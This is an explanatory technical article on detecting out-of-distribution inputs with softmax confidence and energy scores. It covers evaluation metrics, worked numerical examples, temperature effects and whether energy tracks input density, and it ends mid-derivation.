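# Energy scores and softmax confidence for detecting unfamiliar inputs: accuracy and computational cost

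## What is an unfamiliar input, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that lie outside the data for which a machine-learning model was built. It matters especially for classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list even when no class fits. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier should reject a selfie, but an ordinary one labels it as a dish. Mistakes can be more serious when a foreign and possibly allergenic material turns up on a food-sorting line, an example from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026).

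Softmax confidence and the energy score can both warn of unfamiliar inputs with little extra computation, because they use numbers that the classifier already computes. Softmax confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted class. The energy score uses the raw outputs from which softmax calculates that probability.

### What a classifier outputs

Suppose a neural network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. Most of the network turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. For each class, the last layer, which is linear, multiplies every feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the products, usually along with a constant. The result is one raw number per class, called a logit.

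Take a network with only two features and no constants. The weights are 1.5 and 1 for cat, 0.5 and 1 for dog, and 1 and −1 for horse. If a photograph of a cat produces the feature values 2 and 1, the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities. With f_i for the logit of class i and K classes, it is

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

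The three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for horse.

Suppose the same network receives a photograph of an airplane, and the features are 1 and 0.5. The logits are then 2, 1 and 0.5, the probabilities are 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, and the answer is again "cat". Softmax has no entry for "none of these", and the division forces the three entries to add up to 100%, so the largest can never fall below one third (or 1/K with K classes). This design suits the closed-world assumption that every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data.

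The airplane received a lower probability than the cat, but this is not guaranteed. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if its image happens to contain the features that separate cats from dogs. Training on cats and dogs does not require a network to learn the features that separate animals from aircraft.

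### Familiar, near and far

An in-distribution (ID) input is of the same kind, and from the same classes, as the data on which the classifier was trained. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside that data. "Outside" is ambiguous, because an input can differ from the training data in its class (semantic shift) or only in its appearance (covariate shift). Most of the field reserves "OOD" for new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a blurry photograph of a dog as an ID input that a good classifier should label correctly. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where the operator may want the model to refuse any input that deviates from the training data.

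In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe several research communities that worked on this problem under different names, largely in isolation. Open-set recognition research, for instance, usually splits one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas OOD research tends to take unknown inputs from other datasets.

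Some OOD inputs resemble the training data much more than others do. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark suite, classified them by type of shift. Near-OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only in their classes, while far-OOD inputs also differ plainly in style or domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues take near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, which shows other objects but comes from the same parent collection. Their far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery.

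This rule is difficult to apply to ImageNet because its thousand classes cover so much that nearness in meaning is hard to define. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so reports that near-OOD detection is harder there partly reflect the grouping. There also seems to be a real difference between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, describe detection as mature for far-OOD inputs but still weak for near-OOD ones. Their explanation is that far-OOD inputs largely fail to activate the features typical of the predicted class, whereas near-OOD inputs activate them much as ID inputs do.

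### A score and a threshold

A post-hoc detector is added to an already trained classifier. It gives each input a single number, its score, and compares that score with a threshold. In the formulation of Krumpl and colleagues, the detector accepts an input as ID if its score reaches the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. It works without retraining the network, which can be prohibitively expensive in production, and without OOD examples for setting the threshold, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive or what share of the traffic they will make up.

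The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class. In the example above it is 0.844 for the cat and 0.629 for the airplane, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept the cat and flag the airplane. In practice the threshold comes from ID data alone. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets it so that a high fraction of ID inputs pass. With 1,000 held-out ID inputs and a target of 95%, the threshold is the score that 950 of them reach.

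### Ten inputs, worked by hand

Raw accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector. If OOD inputs are rare, a detector that accepts everything is nearly always right. Researchers therefore use measures that treat the two groups separately, and a toy set of five ID and five OOD inputs is enough to show how they behave. Two detectors, A and B, score the same ten inputs, with higher scores meaning more familiar:

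| | Scores of the five ID inputs | Scores of the five OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Detector B | 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 |

**AUROC** stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves from high to low. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The toy set contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Under detector A, the four highest ID inputs outscore all five OOD inputs, which makes 20 pairs, and the fifth, at 0.40, outscores only the one at 0.30, so the AUROC is 21 of 25, or 84%. Under detector B, the ID inputs outscore 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 OOD inputs respectively,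 so the AUROC is 18 of 25, or 72%, which makes detector A look clearly better.

**FPR95**, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only five ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, since accepting four would reach only 80%. For detector A, the threshold must drop to 0.40, which accepts four of the five OOD inputs and gives an FPR95 of 80%. For detector B, it can stay at 0.70, which accepts two OOD inputs and gives an FPR95 of 40%. Detector B looks clearly better on this metric.

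AUROC and FPR95 give different results because Detector A gives one familiar (ID) image a very low score, although it otherwise separates the groups well. That image is ranked wrongly in four of the 25 pairs that determine the AUROC, but it sets the threshold for FPR95. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, most of which an operator would never use. FPR95 measures performance at one plausible threshold, so it is sensitive to the lowest ID scores.

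Papers also differ on what FPR95 means. Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as the positive class, as above, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *MorphSNN* (2026) instead defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD as the positive class. The choice can change which detector ranks higher. To catch all five OOD inputs in the toy set, either detector must flag everything that scores 0.90 or less. Detector A then wrongly flags one ID input (20%) and detector B wrongly flags four (80%), so the ranking reverses again. AUROC is the same under either convention.

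Such disagreements occur in real results, though they are usually smaller. Shin and Kim compare MSP with MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as the score, on near-OOD images with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. MaxLogit has the better AUROC (76.46% against 76.02%) but the worse FPR95 (67.85% against 65.68%). Because they work within the OpenOOD v1.5 framework, the FPR95 figures are probably shares of ID inputs flagged, not of OOD inputs accepted.

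**AUPR**, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the mix of inputs as well as their scores. Precision is the share of true positives among the inputs that the detector labels positive, and recall is the share of all positives that it finds. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive input. For detector A with ID as positive, the first four inputs are all ID, so the precision at each is 1. The fifth ID input is ninth in the ranking, where the precision is 5/9. The average is 91%, compared with 73% for detector B. With OOD as positive and the ranking read from the bottom, the averages are 81% for detector A and 83% for detector B. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which class is positive.

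AUPR also means little without the proportions of ID and OOD inputs. If each OOD input in the toy set appeared ten times, Detector A's AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but its AUPR with ID as positive would fall from 91% to 82%, because the last ID input would rank below forty OOD inputs instead of four. A random detector's AUPR roughly equals the share of positives, so it would fall from about 50% to about 9%.

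### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a simple benchmark for others to beat in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They observed that correctly classified inputs tend to receive a higher top probability than misclassified or OOD inputs, so a number that every softmax classifier already produces could be used to detect both.

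Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the idea on images, text and speech. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. For text classifiers trained on some news topics and tested on the rest, AUROCs were between 75% and 95%. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% with tweets and 61% with weblogs, which were unusually close to the training data. In speech recognition, a network that transcribes English sounds separated clean recordings from ones with background noise almost perfectly, and from Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85%. This type of network outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most time steps, so they left the blank out before computing the probabilities.

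They also warn against reading the probability as literal confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so the probability is rarely spread evenly over the classes. Yet MSP separated the same noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%. This is possible because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, and most real digits receive a top probability above 91%. A threshold set on ID data can exploit that difference, which a user who sees only "91%" has no way of knowing about.

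Hendrycks and Gimpel found another weakness of MSP in a further speech experiment. They used a different network, whose error rate hardly rose when they added noise (from 29.69% to an average of 30.43%). MSP detected these altered recordings much less well, with an AUROC of 70% for car noise and 68% for restaurant noise. An extra module, trained to assess how well the network could reconstruct its input, reached 98% and 95%. MSP did worse because it depends on the classifier's uncertainty, which the noise did not raise even though it made the recordings unfamiliar.

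Li and colleagues object more generally that scores based on a classifier's outputs measure uncertainty about which known label applies, rather than uncertainty about whether any label applies. Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low. For example, many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure of the label even though the image is familiar. On such images, output-based scores separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

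Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020 because networks can assign very high softmax confidence to inputs far from their training data. They compute the score from the logits before softmax normalises them.

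## How does the energy score differ from softmax confidence?

The energy score is the natural logarithm of the softmax denominator, the sum of all the exponentiated logits:

energy score = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

The photograph of a cat in the earlier example has logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials add up to 64.7, so its energy score is log 64.7, or 4.170. The exponentials of the airplane's logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 add up to 11.8, so its energy score is 2.464. A detector compares the energy score with a threshold, as it does with softmax confidence, but the threshold is not a probability because an energy score can be any number, including a negative one.

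The name "energy" comes from statistical physics. Liu and colleagues treat the classes as possible states of a system and define the energy of each state as minus its logit, so likely classes have low energy. The sum of exponentials is then the system's partition function, and minus its logarithm is the free energy. Free energy tends to be lower for ID inputs, so Liu and colleagues reverse its sign before applying a threshold. Papers differ on whether to include the minus sign when defining energy. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), which deals with classifiers that sort users' written requests, keeps it, while Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) leave it out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*. The formula above has no minus sign, so a higher score means a more familiar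 input.

### The largest logit and the remainder

Write f_max for the largest logit. Every exponential in the sum contains the factor exp(f_max), which can come out in front:

exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K) = exp(f_max) × [exp(f_1 − f_max) + … + exp(f_K − f_max)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

energy score = f_max + R, where R = log[exp(f_1 − f_max) + … + exp(f_K − f_max)].

The remainder R depends only on how far the other logits lie below the largest. The largest logit contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum in square brackets, and every other logit contributes between 0 and 1. The sum therefore lies between 1 and K, so R lies between 0 and log K. R is close to 0 when one logit is much larger than the rest and reaches log K when all logits are equal.

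The same bracket appears in softmax confidence. MSP is exp(f_max) divided by the full sum, so the factor exp(f_max) cancels:

MSP = 1 / [exp(f_1 − f_max) + … + exp(f_K − f_max)], and therefore log MSP = −R.

For the cat, R is 4.170 − 4 = 0.170, and exp(−0.170) gives back the MSP of 0.844. Taking the logarithm of a score doesn't change how it ranks inputs, so MSP ranks them by R alone, and a larger R lowers the score. MaxLogit ranks inputs by f_max alone. The energy score is the sum of f_max and R, so a larger R raises the score.

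Shijo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the formulas. The logits below the largest have a positive sign in the energy score and a negative sign in MSP, and MaxLogit leaves them out. They write log MSP as the largest logit, f_max, minus the log of the softmax denominator. MSP does not depend on the size of f_max, even though f_max appears in this formula, because the log of the denominator equals f_max + R and the f_max terms cancel.

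Because of the opposite signs, the same change in the logits can lower MSP and raise the energy score. Suppose the cat in the photograph looked a little more like a dog, so that the dog logit rose from 2 to 3 while the others stayed the same. MSP would fall from 0.844 to 0.705, as expected for a less clear image, but the energy score would rise from 4.170 to 4.349. This increase of 0.179 is exactly the amount by which log MSP would fall.

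For most confident predictions, R is small, so the energy score is nearly the same as MaxLogit. An MSP of 0.99 corresponds to an R of 0.01, an MSP of 0.9 to 0.11, and an MSP of 0.5 to 0.69. Among inputs with an MSP of at least 0.5, the energy score and MaxLogit can therefore rank two inputs differently only if their largest logits are within 0.69 of each other.

The identities are correct, but they don't establish which score detects OOD inputs better, although some authors use them to argue that energy must be. Liu and colleagues note that log MSP equals the free energy plus f_max. Free energy tends to be low for ID inputs and f_max high, so the two offset each other, and they call MSP a biased score for that reason. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* presents the same algebra as a theoretical proof that energy outperforms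 MSP. But suppose a classifier's largest logit is always 10, and R is lower for every ID input than for any OOD input. MSP would separate the two groups perfectly, and the energy score would rank every pair the wrong way round. Energy has the advantage only if the largest logit carries information that R lacks, which depends on the network and its inputs. Shijo and colleagues found that each of the three scores was the best on one network.

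### Three logit vectors

Three invented outputs of a three-class classifier show how the scores can disagree.

For the logits (10, 4, 2), the differences from the largest logit are 0, −6 and −8. Their exponentials are 1, 0.0025 and 0.0003, which add up to 1.0028. R is the logarithm of this sum, 0.003, so the energy score is 10 + 0.003 = 10.003. MSP is 1/1.0028, or 0.997.

For (5, −1, −3), the differences are again 0, −6 and −8. R and MSP are therefore the same as before, but the energy score is only 5.003.

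For (5, 5, 5), all three differences are 0 and the bracket adds up to 3. R is log 3, or 1.099, so the energy score is 6.099 and MSP is 0.333, the lowest value possible with three classes.

| Logits | MaxLogit | R | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 2) | 10 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 10.003 |
| (5, −1, −3) | 5 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 5.003 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 5 | 1.099 | 0.333 | 6.099 |

MSP gives the first two vectors the same score, and MaxLogit gives the last two the same score. The energy score differs for all three, but it is higher for a three-way tie than for a confident prediction. With a threshold of 6, an energy detector would accept the tied input and flag the one the classifier labels with 99.7% confidence.

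The size of this effect depends on the number of classes, because R can be as large as log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. If all thousand classes had a logit of 5, the energy score would be 11.9, the same as for a confident prediction with a largest logit of 11.9. Exact ties do not occur in practice, but many classes with much lower logits can together raise R. If every other logit is 7 below the largest, R is only 0.002 with three classes, but with a thousand it is 0.65 and MSP falls to 0.52.

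### The published example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy by scoring two images with a network trained on CIFAR-10. One image is from CIFAR-10, and the other is OOD because it comes from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The MSP is 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

Applying the identities to the two images shows that their largest logits account for nearly all of the 4.08 gap between their energy scores. For the house number, R is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so the largest logit must be about 7.10. For the CIFAR-10 image, R is even smaller and the largest logit is about 11.19. MaxLogit would therefore have separated the two images just as well.

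MSP also ranks these two images correctly, since 1.0 is more than 0.99. The energy score's wider gap doesn't in itself improve AUROC or FPR95, which depend only on the ranking. But many familiar and unfamiliar inputs have an MSP close to 1, and their order then depends on tiny differences in R. The energy score instead ranks these inputs by the size of their largest logits. One pair of images isn't enough to tell how often this ranking is better.

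In the extreme case, rounding removes the order altogether. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of training instabilities, describes how this happens in 32-bit arithmetic. Once the largest logit exceeds the next by more than about 16, the exponentials of the other differences are too small to change the result when the computer adds them to 1. The bracket comes out as exactly 1 and R as exactly 0. All such inputs have an MSP of 1, but their energy scores equal their largest logits and can still differ.

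### Adding a constant to every logit

The vector (5, −1, −3) is (10, 4, 2) with 5 subtracted from every entry. MSP is the same for both because softmax ignores any such shift. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), both above and below the division line, and the factor cancels. In the energy score nothing cancels:

log(exp(f_1 + c) + … + exp(f_K + c)) = c + log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

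Adding a constant c to every logit leaves softmax confidence unchanged but shifts the energy score by exactly c. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, describe this as an extra degree of freedom in the logits. They added a second training objective to use it, so that the log of the softmax denominator would reflect how probable the image itself is. Liu and colleagues instead compute the score from ordinary classifiers, where it may or may not track the density of inputs.

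If c is the same for every input, all energy scores shift by the same amount, and an operator only has to shift the threshold to match. But c may also differ between inputs, which can change their energy ranking without changing any probability.

We can show this with the two-feature network from the earlier example by subtracting 2 from the first weight of every class and leaving the second weights unchanged. The first weight falls from 1.5 to −0.5 for cat, from 0.5 to −1.5 for dog and from 1 to −1 for horse. The cat photograph, with features of 2 and 1, now has logits of 0, −2 and −3 instead of 4, 2 and 1. The airplane, with features of 1 and 0.5, has logits of 0, −1 and −1.5 instead of 2, 1 and 0.5. All three logits fall by 4 for the cat and by 2 for the airplane, so the probabilities of "cat" are still 84.4% and 62.9%. The energy scores, however, change from 4.170 to 0.170 for the cat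 and from 2.464 to 0.464 for the airplane, which makes the airplane look more familiar than the cat.

The altered network makes the same predictions as the original, with the same confidence and the same training loss. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability given to the correct class. For a correctly classified input, this equals −log MSP, or R. Training therefore reduces R directly, but the loss does not fix the overall level of the logits.

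*Grokking or Glitching?* explains why the level does not vary freely in practice. For each training input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class i is the feature vector multiplied by p_i, or by p_i − 1 if i is the correct class. The probabilities add up to 1, so these multipliers add up to 0 over the classes, and a step of plain gradient descent leaves the average weight vector unchanged. Such steps therefore cannot produce a change like the one in the example, which moved the weights of all classes in the same direction.

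The guarantee holds only in exact arithmetic. When the probability of the correct class is rounded to exactly 1, that class stops contributing to the gradient while the other classes still contribute small amounts, so the average weight vector starts to drift. In the study, this drift reinforced itself in networks trained for very long without regularisation (penalties that keep weights small), until even the logits of correct classes were very negative. Such a network would still have softmax confidence close to 1 on the training data, but its energy scores would be far below zero. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the instability.

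Offsets can also differ between classes, in which case they do affect softmax. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, keep the 2020 formula and say it preserves information about the scale of the logits that MSP loses. But they argue that some classes receive systematically larger logits than others for reasons unrelated to the input. They therefore subtract each class's average logit over a set of ID validation images before calculating the energy score. If the "dog" logit averages 2 over all those images, a dog logit of 5 becomes 3.

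### The mean logit and the small probabilities

A further identity relates the energy score to all the probabilities instead of only the largest. By the definition of softmax, the log probability of class i is its logit minus the log of the denominator:

log p_i = f_i − energy score.

Averaging both sides over the K classes and rearranging gives

energy score = mean logit − average of log p_i.

For (10, 4, 2), the mean logit is 5.333 and the log probabilities are −0.003, −6.003 and −8.003, which average −4.669. Subtracting this average from the mean logit gives 10.003 when calculated from the unrounded values. For (5, 5, 5), the mean logit is 5 and each log probability is −1.099, so the same subtraction gives 6.099.

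The negative average of log p_i measures how uneven the probabilities are. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) start from nearly the same quantity to build a detector. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from a uniform distribution to the softmax output. This divergence equals the negative average of log p_i minus the constant log K. It is 0 when all classes have the same probability, and they expect it to be larger for ID inputs because the classifier concentrates its prediction on one class.

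This is consistent with the first identity, in which ties raise the energy score, because the two results hold different quantities fixed. Pulling the other two logits up to 5 while the largest stays at 5 raises the energy score, whereas pulling the logits together around a fixed *mean* lowers it. The tie (5, 5, 5) scores higher than (5, −1, −3) because its mean logit is 4.667 higher, which outweighs the 3.571 it loses from having less uneven logits. Subtracting each vector's mean would reverse the order, leaving scores of 1.099 for the tie and 4.669 for the confident prediction. How often an energy detector scores ties above confident predictions thus depends on how much the mean logit varies between inputs.

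The negative mean of log p_i also depends on probabilities that MSP discards. For example, MSP is 0.9 for two inputs with the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001). The mean of log p_i is −2.03 for the first and −3.87 for the second, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number. If their mean logits are equal, the energy score is 1.84 higher for the second input, for which the classifier has in effect ruled out one class.

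Some evidence suggests that the small probabilities help detection. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) compares two detection scores, MSP and minus the average of log p_i, and argues for the second on the grounds that it takes account of classes with small probability. Switching from MSP to the second score raised the average AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5% for a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and from 90.6% to 92.5% for one trained on scenes. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the average rose only from 97.8% to 97.9%. All these networks had received extra training on outliers, which taught them to spread their probabilities evenly across classes when given unfamiliar inputs. This training favors a score that measures evenness, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

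### What temperature does

The general formula for the energy score includes a temperature T, a positive number that divides the logits before exponentiation and multiplies the logarithm afterwards:

energy score at T = T × log(exp(f_1/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)).

With T = 1 this is the formula used so far. Taking out the largest logit as before gives

energy score at T = f_max + T × log[exp((f_1 − f_max)/T) + … + exp((f_K − f_max)/T)].

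The term in brackets still lies between 1 and K, so the score lies between f_max and f_max + T log K. As T approaches 0, these bounds converge and the energy score approaches MaxLogit.

As T grows, all the values f_i/T approach 0, where exp(x) is approximately 1 + x. The sum of the exponentials is then about K + (f_1 + … + f_K)/T, which is K × (1 + mean logit/T). Its logarithm is about log K + mean logit/T, and multiplying by T gives

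energy score at large T ≈ T log K + mean logit.

The first part is the same for every input and has no effect on the ranking. At high temperatures the energy score therefore ranks inputs by their mean logit. The three vectors show the transition. The table gives their scores after subtracting T log K, which makes different temperatures comparable:

| Logits | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 1000 |
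|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 2) | 9.89 | 8.90 | 5.94 | 5.34 |
| (5, −1, −3) | 4.89 | 3.90 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

As the temperature rises, the lead of (10, 4, 2) over the tie shrinks from 4.89 to 0.34. A confident prediction with lower competing logits loses its lead altogether. The vector (10, −2, −5) scores 10.0 at T = 1, well above the tie's 6.1, but its mean logit is only 1, so the tie scores much higher at a high temperature.

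Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1000 on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that FPR95 increased. They attribute this to more uniform predictions at high temperatures, which make the energy scores of ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart, and recommend T = 1. The limit suggests a more specific explanation. At T = 1000 the score is practically the mean logit, and ordinary training does little to make the mean logit informative, because gradient steps do not change the average weight vector. The contrast between the logits adds only 0.006 to the score of (10, 4, 2), so a difference of 0.01 in the mean logit would outweigh it.

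The result does not hold for every way of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) used training data that included OOD images, so the energy scores of those images bunched together at the low end. With this training, a large T smoothed the distribution of scores and widened the gap between ID and OOD inputs.

Temperature has the opposite effect on MSP. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, found that raising T improved detection with MSP on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with little further gain above about T = 100. The same approximation explains the difference between the two scores. At high T, the bracket in the formula for MSP is about K minus 1/T times the sum of all the gaps f_max − f_i. MSP then ranks inputs by the average gap, which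 is the largest logit minus the mean of the others, whereas raising T removes the largest logit from the energy ranking.

Liang and colleagues also explain why MSP at T = 1 can score an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. A familiar image often has one close competitor and several distant ones, since a dog looks like a cat but not a truck. In the unfamiliar image they show, the remaining logits were all about equally far behind the largest. For example, the logits might be (10, 9, −3) for a dog and (10, 3, 3) for an unfamiliar object. The average gap is 7 in both cases, but at T = 1 MSP is 0.731 for the dog and 0.998 for the unfamiliar object, because the dog's close competitor takes much of the probability. At T = 100 the two values are almost equal (0.3487 and 0.3491), so the close competitor barely lowers the dog's score relative to the unfamiliar object's. The energy score at T = 1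 is higher for the dog (10.313 against 10.002), because a larger R raises the energy score and the dog has the larger R.

LogitGap, a score from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), uses the high-temperature limit of MSP directly by subtracting the average of the other logits from the largest. The rationale is that ID inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and lower remaining ones. Like MSP, LogitGap doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit, so it gives 7 for both (10, 4, 2) and (5, −1, −3). It gives 0 when all logits are equal, as in (5, 5, 5), and unlike MSP, it has no upper limit.

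## Does low energy mean that an input is familiar?

Liu and colleagues prefer energy to softmax confidence on the theoretical ground that energy is "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs, which is roughly how common similar inputs are in the training data. If so, an input with low energy (a high energy score) would come from a region where training data are plentiful, and the score would measure familiarity directly. This would be surprising, because an ordinary classifier learns only to choose between labels.

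### A density made from logits

The argument comes from Grathwohl and colleagues, who use the logits to define a joint density of images and classes. The density of image x together with class i is exp(f_i(x))/Z, where Z is the total of these exponentials over all classes and all possible images. Adding up the classes gives the density of the image alone:

p(x) = [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))] / Z, and therefore log p(x) = energy score − log Z.

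Nobody can compute Z for realistic images, but a detector doesn't need it. Z is the same for every input to a given network, so ranking inputs by energy score gives the same order as ranking them by this density.

However, the equation is a definition, not a finding about trained classifiers. Almost any function of an image can define a density this way, even the negative of the energy score, which would rank all images in reverse. The ranking is useful only if the network's density resembles the density of the training data.

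Grathwohl and colleagues train their network, the joint energy model, to produce this resemblance. The log of the joint density is the sum of log p(x), for the image, and log p(y|x), for its label y. They train the label term with cross-entropy. For the image term, they start from random noise or a previously generated image and change it in 20 small, slightly random steps towards a higher energy score. They then adjust the weights to raise the energy score of real images and lower that of generated ones. If the network gives high scores to images unlike the training data, the steps tend to generate such images, and training then lowers their scores, which ordinary classifier training has no step to do.

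### What cross-entropy leaves open

As the previous section showed, cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it does not fix the overall level of the logits. Each logit can be written as f_i = log p_i + c(x), where c(x) may differ between inputs. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the exponentials of the logits add up to exp(c(x)), so the energy score is c(x). A classifier with perfect probabilities could therefore give any input any energy score.

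Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe one case in which energy matches density. They assume that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around a class mean, with the same spread for every class, and that all classes are equally common. If each logit is minus half the squared distance to the class mean, measured relative to the spread, then the exponentials of the logits are proportional to the class densities, and the energy score equals the log density plus a constant.

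Multiplying out the squared distance produces one term that is the same for every class. Removing that term makes the logits linear in the input, like those from the last layer of a network. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but energy no longer follows density.

Their illustration uses a single number x as input, with class means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared-distance logits are −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2. Dropping the shared term −x²/2 leaves 2x − 2 and −2x − 2. The scores at four inputs are:

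| x | MSP, either version | Energy score, squared-distance logits | Energy score, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | −32.00 | 18.00 |

Training data are common near 2 and almost absent at 10. The squared-distance score is correspondingly lower at 10, but 10 appears the most familiar of the four inputs under both the linear score and MSP.

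Morteza and Li then computed squared-distance logits from the features of trained networks, estimating the class means and the spread from training data. Averaged over six OOD datasets, FPR95 for a CIFAR-100 classifier was 57.03%, compared with 73.60% for the ordinary energy score. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 was worse (37.21% against 33.01%), although AUROC improved from 91.88% to 93.23%. So a score with more reason to follow density was not always the better detector. One likely reason is that real features are not Gaussian. Müller and Hein report in *Mahalanobis++* that feature vectors vary strongly in length, which severely violates the Gaussian assumption.

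In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) train the network with every feature vector scaled to length 1. If the spread is the same in all directions, the term missing from the linear logits depends only on this length, so scaling makes it constant. They assume that all classes are equally common and that each class's features cluster around one direction, following a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian on a sphere. They prove that, under these assumptions, an energy score at a matching temperature ranks inputs by the density of their features.

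Yixuan Li co-wrote the 2020, 2021 and 2024 papers, and the latest is more cautious about ordinary classifiers. In it, Li and the other co-authors describe existing scores as often heuristic and write that these scores "cannot be rigorously interpreted as likelihood". Their theorem requires special training and concerns the density of features, not images, so two very different images that produce the same features would still receive the same score.

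### What ordinary training does to the score

The loss does not determine the energy score, but training still influences it. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the correct class, which dominates the sum in the free energy, and so lowers the free energy of in-distribution inputs. A short derivation shows when this is true.

For an input with correct class y, cross-entropy equals the energy score minus f_y. Suppose a small gradient step of size η acts directly on the logits. It adds η(1 − p_y) to the correct logit and subtracts ηp_i from every other one. Raising any logit f_i by a small amount raises the energy score by p_i times that amount, so the total effect is

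change in energy score ≈ η × [p_y − (p_1² + … + p_K²)].

If the classifier is correct, p_y is the largest probability, so each p_i² is at most p_y × p_i. These products add up to p_y, so the squares add up to at most p_y and the change is never negative. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, the squares add up to 0.727 and the bracket is 0.844 − 0.727 = 0.117. If the photograph's label were "dog", the bracket would be 0.114 − 0.727 = −0.613, and the step would lower the energy score.

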